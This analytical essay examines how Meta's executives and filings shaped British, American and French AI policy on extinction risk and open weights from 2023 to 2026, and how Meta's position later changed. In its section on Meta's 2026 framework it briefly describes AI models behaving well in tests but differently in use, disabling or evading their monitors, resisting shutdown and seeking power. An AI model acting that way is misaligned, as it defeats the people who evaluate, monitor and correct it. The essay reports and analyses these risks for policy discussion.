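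Both sentences are consistent with Clegg's views, but the committee's discussion of existential risk cites no evidence from Meta. It quotes Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, who saw no strong existential risk from language models. It also quotes researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. It cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others, for the complaint that such fears were a distraction.

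Two weeks after the summit, Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president for policy, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He told the peers that, by most accounts, superintelligence was "pretty far away from" the present, "but we obviously need to think about it". He also called the summit a "seminal moment". He gave no hint that Meta's chief AI scientist thought the fear of extinction preposterous.

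Dame Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". In July she had compared releasing open models to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. She thought ministers were too preoccupied with safety and security even though she worried about what Meta was doing, so Parliament could hear that complaint from someone other than Meta.

The committee's reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than "exaggerated". It judged that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and very probably not within ten, but accepted that there was no consensus about their likelihood in the longer term. Russell had told it that current systems could not make and carry out long-term plans, but that he could not be certain researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. These judgments are a reason to think the danger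 was not imminent. Calling a concern exaggerated requires identifying whose estimate is too high, and the Extinction Statement gave neither a probability nor a date.

The committee also took smaller disasters seriously. It defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 1,000 people in the UK and caused tens of billions in damage, and said nobody could rule one out within three years. It worried that there were no agreed warning signs. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be "naïve".

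### Probabilities in the Senate

Senators heard the disagreement about extinction on 6 December 2023, when Chuck Schumer devoted the eighth of his private AI forums to doomsday scenarios. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), he opened by giving each of the 17 participants up to 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from human-level AI. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a p(doom) in double digits, while several others said zero.

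Russell told Miller that the people who said the risk was zero coincided "almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest. Russell was a participant and had taken a side himself. Financial interest also can't explain everyone's view of the risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI had representatives in the room, and the heads of both companies had signed the Extinction Statement.

Nobody from Meta took part. The best-known sceptics were Andrew Ng, LeCun's ally against the pause letter, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) did not mention any division over extinction. He listed points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, was "key to decreasing existential risk".

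Sunak's proposal for an expert panel led to the international AI safety reports, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, described wide disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI. Some experts thought it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This range of opinion was closer to what surveys of AI researchers had found than Sunak's "never" or the Lords' "exaggerated". LeCun may have had some influence simply as a colleague, because he and Bengio had argued about the question since at least 2019. But by 2025 Bengio could have described the same range from the surveys alone.

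### Britain and open weights

There is stronger evidence that Meta influenced policy on open weights. Sherman gave the Lords Meta's usual case for openness, but said the company was "not dogmatic" and had sometimes decided against release.

The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the committee, put to Sherman a remark by Ian Hogarth, the head of the government's taskforce, that closed systems give governments "something closer to an off switch". Sherman admitted that open models raised additional challenges and asked the peers to be specific about the risks that worried them. The chair then asked whether anyone could recall a model that proved unsafe. Sherman said it depended on the technology, and talked about checks before release, guidance for developers and licence terms. Weights that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

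The Lords committee reached that answer independently, writing that there was no "undo" function. But it thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It wanted new rules to avoid stifling companies that released low-risk open models, and it wanted the AI Safety Institute to look for ways to track released models and to review how safe it was to publish weights.

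The committee did cite Meta here. It referred to the exchange with Sherman and Microsoft's witness when it said that a community of outside developers could improve open models quickly, and it referred to Meta's written evidence on the spread of more capable ones. It also cited a news report about protesters who accused Meta of "irreversible proliferation". These citations document Meta's influence, but the committee used the company as an example of the danger as well as a source on the benefits.

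The influence of other witnesses is easier to see than Meta's. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open image models, asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended making market competition "an explicit policy objective". It also held a session with witnesses including Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, where, according to the transcript, the chair hoped to understand the concerns of open-source supporters. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, had already concluded that a healthy market needed both open and closed models at the frontier.

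The government was more cautious. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the committee that he would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen in their current state, but that he worried about what the next generation would do for malicious users. In July, Clegg had made much the same distinction between current and future models. Microsoft's witness had also made it, welcoming open models in general but doubting that companies should publish the most capable future ones. The minister could have taken the idea from either company or reached it himself.

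### The American inquiry

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, just before the summit. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards. The largest Llama 2 model was big enough to qualify, but Meta's tests had found little sign that it was dangerous enough.

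The order told the Commerce Department to ask the public about the risks and benefits of open weights and to report back, but it did not restrict them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation in February 2024.

Meta (2024) replied in March, arguing mainly that if the United States restricted its companies, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values. It compared such limits to the export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government had largely abandoned as counterproductive. It also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security", because they can leak or be stolen. Meta's first LLaMA had itself leaked. Leaks show that secrecy is unreliable, but it can still help, because a closed model might not leak, while a published one is available to everyone.

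Meta conceded more than its public rhetoric suggested. It wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced" and that researchers might need to see a highly advanced one first. It had released only a demonstration of Audiobox, which generates speech and sound, because people might use it to impersonate others, and had withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. It added that publishing might not make business sense once training a model cost more than $1 billion. The summary of its recommendations relies on economic and national interests and does not mention extinction, so an official could accept it and still think LeCun was wrong about superintelligence.

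### What the Commerce Department decided

In July 2024, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose to monitor for risks without restricting the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

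The agency wanted officials to gather evidence, judge it against agreed thresholds and then act, if necessary by restricting access to models. Among other things, it wanted them to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. The government has roughly that long to study a new ability in models that companies can still withdraw, before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A gap of a few weeks would leave little time to act.

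NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a dangerous model. If that model was open, the restriction would come too late.

The government left Meta's current models alone, which was the most important thing Meta had asked for. Meta did not get everything, because NTIA left open the option of future restrictions and was willing to compel audits if they became appropriate. NTIA said it based its findings largely on public comments and meetings with experts, but Meta's was one of 332 comments by the agency's count. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which counted 362, lists several others in favour of openness, including a joint letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

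NTIA's analysis centered on marginal risk, an idea Clegg had relied on to defend Llama 2 and Meta had used again in its comment. But the agency's endnotes for this analysis repeatedly cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 academic paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. That paper is a better-documented source for NTIA's reasoning than Meta is.

Meta's models appear in the endnotes as a source of risk. One endnote cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals were using Llama 2. Another quotes a comment from the Center for a New American Security that leading Chinese laboratories had trained models of similar quality using Llama's architecture and training process. This complicates Meta's claim that openness protects America's lead, because America's competitors can learn how to build their own models from one that sets the world's standard. The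 record shows that Meta took part in the inquiry, but it is only plausible that Meta influenced the finding.

### France

LeCun had his most direct access to policy in France, where he sat on the government's AI commission. Unlike a company giving evidence, a member of such a body can discuss drafts and object to sentences. The commission published its report in March 2024, but his membership does not show which recommendations were his.

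France also had its own reasons to favor open models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, sat on the same commission, and France's digital minister had signed Mozilla's statement the previous autumn. A French government that wanted a national champion would probably have supported open models even if LeCun had never spoken about extinction.

### Who was capturing whom?

A House of Lords committee reported "mounting concern" about regulatory capture, which it thought could happen through lobbying or because officials who lacked technical knowledge came to depend on companies. It called the risk "real and growing" and wanted outsiders to challenge the government's plans systematically.

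LeCun had made this charge more prominently than almost anyone, but the committee drew it mainly from others. Its witnesses included Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, and Andreessen Horowitz, which warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. A footnote documents the link to Meta's criticism, citing a Bloomberg article whose headline featured the reply of Google DeepMind's chief, who had called the criticism preposterous.

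LeCun had accused only his rivals of trying to win favourable rules, but the committee suspected Meta as well. It described a race between developers of open and closed models, each "seeking a beneficial regulatory framework", and named both the AI Alliance, backed by Meta and IBM, and the Frontier Model Forum as groups promoting their members' positions.

Sherman made the argument more calmly when the committee discussed licences. Microsoft wanted governments to license the developers of the most capable future models, as well as the data centres that train them. Sherman said companies the size of Microsoft or Meta could cope with this but smaller ones could not. He preferred a system like one then under discussion in the European Union, in which a company must assess its own model before release and keep a record. Baroness Harding compared this to company accounts, which follow a common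 standard but don't need government approval in advance. Sherman agreed and said a regulator could "come behind" and check the work.

This would be much cheaper for small firms, and it addresses the fear that licences would protect the largest companies. The comparison with accounts fails for open weights, though, because a company cannot recall a released model the way it can correct false accounts. The company's own judgment would therefore be final in the cases where a mistake mattered most.

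The charge met more resistance in Washington. Miller reports that participants in Schumer's doomsday forum discussed whether alarm about AI was genuine or an attempt by companies such as OpenAI to keep out competitors, and that attendees said the group quickly "shut down" the second theory. Martin, writing about Bletchley, thought governments had to guard against regulatory capture but could make no progress without the companies building the technology.

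### Other causes

The best evidence against a large effect from Meta's dissent is that governments acted anyway. Within a few days in the autumn of 2023, Biden signed an order that treated escape from human control as a security risk, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain established an institute to test for the most serious dangers. Meta's objections were well known by then. They may have softened the language or prevented something stricter, but officials did not credit them with this in any text from those weeks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as part of a much wider reversal of policy, which a dispute among computer scientists does not explain.

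When officials did choose a course that suited Meta, they had other reasons for it. The Lords feared that Britain would fall behind and become dependent on a few foreign companies. American officials worried about China, and Schumer thought competition among open-source developers might improve safety, but only if the leading companies became more open. Other companies were also lobbying. The Lords committee noted reports that technology firms such as Google and Microsoft were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI.

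Meta may have influenced policy more by releasing Llama 2 than through its leaders' statements about extinction. Meta told NTIA that, by March 2024, US government departments were building tools on the model. Restricting open weights would then have taken something away from businesses, universities and the government itself, which is politically much harder than banning something nobody has yet. If Meta had kept its models private, officials would have had far less to protect, even if LeCun had made the same speeches.

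## 2024 to 2026: what became of Meta's position

In April 2026, less than three years after Llama 2, Meta launched its best model but did not release the weights. By then it was openly trying to build superintelligence, which Clegg had described as far off in 2023, and its list of catastrophic risks included losing control of AI. LeCun had left the company and still thought the fear of extinction was wrong. Zuckerberg also thought the warnings were exaggerated, but Meta's reasons had changed.

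### Openness at its height

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open-source AI is "necessary for a positive AI future" because it gives more people the benefits, keeps power from gathering in a few companies and makes for safer use (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This went further than his speech to the Senate forum ten months earlier, when he called openness the responsible approach "based on where the technology is now" and promised to reconsider it if AI came close to superintelligence. If openness is necessary for a good future, it is hard to see why a company would give it up just as the technology becomes powerful.

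LeCun had not softened either. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would soon become powerful enough to endanger people, and he called the idea "complete B.S." As in Paris, his dismissal was about the near term. He still expected machines to overtake people eventually, and his answer did not cover what would happen then.

### The 2025 memo

Meanwhile, Meta's models were losing ground. Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, and in 2025 Meta hired a new team and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta also paid $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer.

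At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo setting out Meta's new aim of "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He acknowledged that safety would be critical and suggested that Meta would think carefully about what to open-source, according to Hypebeast's *Mark Zuckerberg Outlines Vision for Personal Superintelligence in Public Letter*. Fortune reported that one danger he named was AI becoming "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". This fear is about people's place in the world and does not imply that anyone will die.

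In the memo, Zuckerberg seems to have been acting on the condition he set in 2023, because he now thought superintelligence close enough to name a laboratory after it. If so, he kept his word, but he had never specified a test for "close", so nobody else could check whether AI had passed it.

Meta's business was changing at the same time. The Nightly reported that the new laboratory prioritized models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. Clegg's explanation of why Meta could afford to give Llama away no longer applied, because Meta would now lose customers by publishing its best model. The memo is therefore weak evidence that Meta had grown more worried about safety, since a company with a model to sell would have written much the same thing.

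### Muse Spark

The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed product. *Life After Llama*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built their projects on Llama. It attributed the decision to Meta's product ambitions and its wish to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

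Constantin notes that Meta's own figures placed Muse Spark fourth on one index, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. Safety could still have been a reason to keep it closed, because a model behind the leaders can be dangerous once anyone can remove its safeguards. But Zuckerberg had said in 2023 that he would reconsider if superintelligence were near, and it would be odd for Meta to conclude that it was when its model ranked fourth.

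### Loss of control becomes a listed risk

On 8 April 2026 Meta also published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It replaced the Frontier AI Framework of 2025, which covered outcomes such as chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The 2026 framework includes a section on loss of control, which Meta described as new.

The method starts from a disaster and works backwards. Meta's staff and outside experts identify an outcome that the company must prevent, then the chains of events that could produce it, then the abilities an AI system would need to play a part. An outcome qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

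- Meta can trace a plausible path to it.
- The harm would be devastating and on a large scale.
- Nobody could bring it about today without general-purpose AI.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Testers then examine a model, usually before its safeguards are in place, and assign it to one of three levels. Meta can release a model at the "moderate or lower" level. A "high" model could contribute substantially to one of the disasters, and Meta will deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a disaster, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and no safeguard would help. Meta promises to keep developing such a model only if the catastrophic risks are acceptable.

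This partly supplied the test missing from Clegg's and Zuckerberg's 2023 promises, because Meta had now named abilities to look for and stated a consequence.

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems powerful enough to matter in the real world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It watches for the failure of two safeguards, people's ability to judge a system before release and their ability to monitor it afterwards, and doesn't try to predict what would happen once control was lost. Judgment before release could fail if research sped up so much that new abilities appeared faster than anyone could test for them, or if a model behaved well in tests and differently in use. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors, or learned what they detect and avoided it.

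In a footnote, Meta adds that it assumes catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended. It also planned to publish a description of how each model should behave, including that it should accept being shut down and not seek power coercively. In 2019, Russell had tried to get LeCun to worry about AI systems resisting shutdown and seeking power, but LeCun had replied that no competent engineer would forget to include safeguards.

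In doing so, Meta did not endorse the Extinction Statement. It notes that the listed outcomes do not necessarily reflect what its current models can do, that the study of loss of control "remains nascent", and that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop and how fast. A company can also prepare for something it considers very unlikely, and may have to if regulators or customers expect it to. Still, the first of Meta's four conditions is that the path to disaster be plausible, which is difficult to reconcile with "preposterous".

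LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company published the first framework and had left before it published the second. The timing is only weak evidence that his views had kept loss of control off the list, because the models had also become far more capable and Meta had a new team of researchers.

### Who approves a release

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risks of using the model within Meta's own AI service were acceptable. Three months later, Meta (2026) found that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the "high" risk level before safeguards. The model stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control, so the high rating must have concerned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or both. Meta added safeguards, concluded that they had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model on its own service.

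The framework therefore had some effect, since it led Meta to find a danger, report it and respond. It left Meta to decide whether the response was good enough. Under the framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, whom the chief AI officer supervises, decides whether to deploy a model. Wang, the chief AI officer, also runs Meta's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Even for a critical model, Meta promises to guard the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

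In August Zuckerberg offered a further check, under which Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The value of this check depends on whether the board can in practice refuse Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder.

### Open weights again

Meta still released open models after the closed release of Muse Spark. On 10 August 2026, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) called its licence "permissive". Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

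A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. Muse Spark Open can still run on a top-end Apple desktop computer. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2.

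By then Meta had better models. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. On 12 October, three days before the open release, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's two most capable models, which developers could reach only through Meta's own services. The stronger one was for subscribers. Meta had not said whether it would publish the models' weights.

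Meta now sells its newest models and gives away an older one. The delay has a reasonable safety argument, since it leaves time for testing and the marginal risk may fall as others publish similar models. But Muse Spark 1.2 was no less dangerous in mid-October, when its commercial value fell because Meta had something better to sell.

The framework is also harder to satisfy with the open release than with any closed one. Version 1.1 had needed safeguards to lower its risk rating from "high". Monitoring and trained refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. For an open model, Meta would have to rely on protections that survive modification, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or show that the model could not help much with causing harm even without safeguards.

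Meta also states in the framework that loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use only inside the company. Attacks with weapons or malware are more likely to come from outsiders misusing a model. By Meta's own analysis, closing a model does little to prevent loss of control, the disaster that most worried Hinton and Bengio. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety, the better reason was the risk of misuse, which the senators had cited in June 2023.

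The European Union's AI Act also rewards some openness, by exempting makers of truly free and open models from some of the documentation they would otherwise owe regulators. Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A company therefore gains much less under the Act from opening its best model than from opening a small one.

### Zuckerberg's new argument

In 2023 Clegg had reassured people by pointing out that existing models were far from superintelligence. Zuckerberg no longer used that argument. In the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, he assumed superintelligence would arrive and called access to it the "defining question of our age", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

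Zuckerberg developed the point in an essay on 10 August. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that he found it "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. He wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for companies and governments, so their success would favour institutions over individuals. He argued that everyone else would be worse off if a few people, businesses or governments controlled superintelligence, or if "AI itself" did, and he proposed distributing it to billions of people.

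The mention of AI itself is new and important. Zuckerberg was counting an AI that nobody controls among the possible holders of power, alongside governments and rival companies. But his remedy works much better against governments and companies. Giving everyone a copy of a powerful tool prevents a monopoly, but if nobody knows how to control the tool, sharing it creates more uncontrolled copies. LeCun's earlier suggestion that some AIs could police others might rescue the argument, provided people could control at least the AIs doing the policing.

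Distributing superintelligence may not bring peace between people either. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compared it to the dragons in the television series House of the Dragon. One dynasty rules through its near-monopoly on dragons until the family splits and each side keeps its own. A balance of power works well when defence is easier than attack or when each side fears retaliation, and nobody yet knows whether superintelligence would meet either condition.

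Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to bring about a pause. Zuckerberg had attributed the same danger of replacement to others in his 2025 memo.

The essay also defended distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Llama 2's licence had forbidden people to use its output to improve other language models. Meta had already relaxed that rule in 2024, but the principle is more attractive to a company trying to catch up than to one in the lead.

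### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. Much as in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were on one side and Meta was on the other, but this time Meta's chief executive gave his reasons within days.

Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that every laboratory has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. He pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also wrote that people would not want to use agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He gave the example of Meta's Muse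 agent, which the company had held back for several months to make it safer and more secure, without calling for everyone else to do the same first.

Zuckerberg repeated the point that week in an interview with the journalist Joanna Stern, who asked him whether AI would kill us. He saw no need for industrywide coordination, a view Stern (2026) summarized in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview* as "Every AI company can police itself." Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he complained of "a lot of rhetoric that is filled with doom" and said he was optimistic about a very positive future for everyone.

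His argument works for faults that customers notice. An agent that books the wrong flight will lose users, and its maker will fix it. Customers have much less reason to punish a company for harm to strangers, and they cannot punish it for a fault that has not yet appeared. Meta's own framework includes the case of a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and such a model could please its users for years. Liability is also a poor deterrent when a disaster would bankrupt the company, and it does not deter at all when no courts would survive to enforce it.

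Meta's history is discouraging on this point. In August it had agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of American states that it had misled the public about the harm its social media did to children and teenagers. The settlement does not prove the claims, but it shows how long liability can take to arrive, and people went on using the products in the meantime.

The delay to the Muse agent is better evidence, since Meta presumably gave something up by waiting. But a company that asks people to trust an assistant with their private affairs has a strong commercial reason to get security right before launch. Amodei was asking companies to do something harder and forgo a more powerful model while their competitors might be building one.

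Zuckerberg shared one concern with people worried about AI risk. He wrote that devoting most computing power to serving people, instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI. Meta's framework treats the ability to do AI research without human help as one of the warning signs for loss of control. Zuckerberg and Amodei both considered this race dangerous, but they disagreed about whether avoiding it required an agreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez placed Zuckerberg closer to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who thought companies should "run as fast as they can" unless they noticed that a product was unsafe.

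### LeCun after Meta

After LeCun left Meta, his opinions were no longer tied to its commercial interest, but they stayed the same. In a May 2026 interview with Axios, he advised people not to listen to the heads of AI companies, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". His consistency supports the view that he was sincere in 2023. However, his new position also gives him an interest, because AMI Labs is building an alternative to the products those companies sell.

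It is a little unclear what he called "extremely destructive". Axios applied the phrase to fears of extinction. Angelo (2026), drawing on the same interview in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, applied it mainly to predictions of mass unemployment. In that interview, he went on to mention depressed high school students who had read both predictions, so he probably meant pessimistic predictions about AI in general.

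LeCun also told Axios that AI was "just another set of tools" and that it was not qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions. That is a fair description of the systems he thought existed in 2026, but not of the machines he was trying to build. He had said in 2023 that machines would one day outthink people in every domain, which nothing produced by an earlier revolution could do.

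### Risk, openness or interest?

Meta had no AI model to sell in 2023 but was charging for several by 2026. It also stopped publishing its best language models and instead published a small one and an older one. Its new commercial interest explains this shift more simply than a change of mind about danger does, because the models Meta holds back are the ones it can charge most for.

The beliefs of Meta's leaders about the risk are harder to establish. The company now tests for loss of control, and Zuckerberg has acknowledged that AI itself might end up with the power. Both would have been unlikely in the summer of 2023. Yet he still speaks about warnings of disaster much as he did in 2017, when he called Musk's warnings irresponsible. The most likely interpretation is that Meta now thinks the danger is real enough to test for, but still thinks each company can manage it alone.

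Records of the decision to keep Muse Spark closed would help to establish Meta's motive if they showed whether executives had weighed test results or expected sales. Meta's future choices will also provide evidence. It would suggest a concern for safety if Meta kept an old model closed because tests had found it dangerous, even after the model had stopped earning money, or if it stopped training a profitable model that had reached the critical level. If Meta instead published each model as soon as a better one was on sale, whatever the tests had found, the motive would appear to be commercial. Muse Wonder will be an early case, since Meta released it without publishing its weights or ruling out publishing them later.
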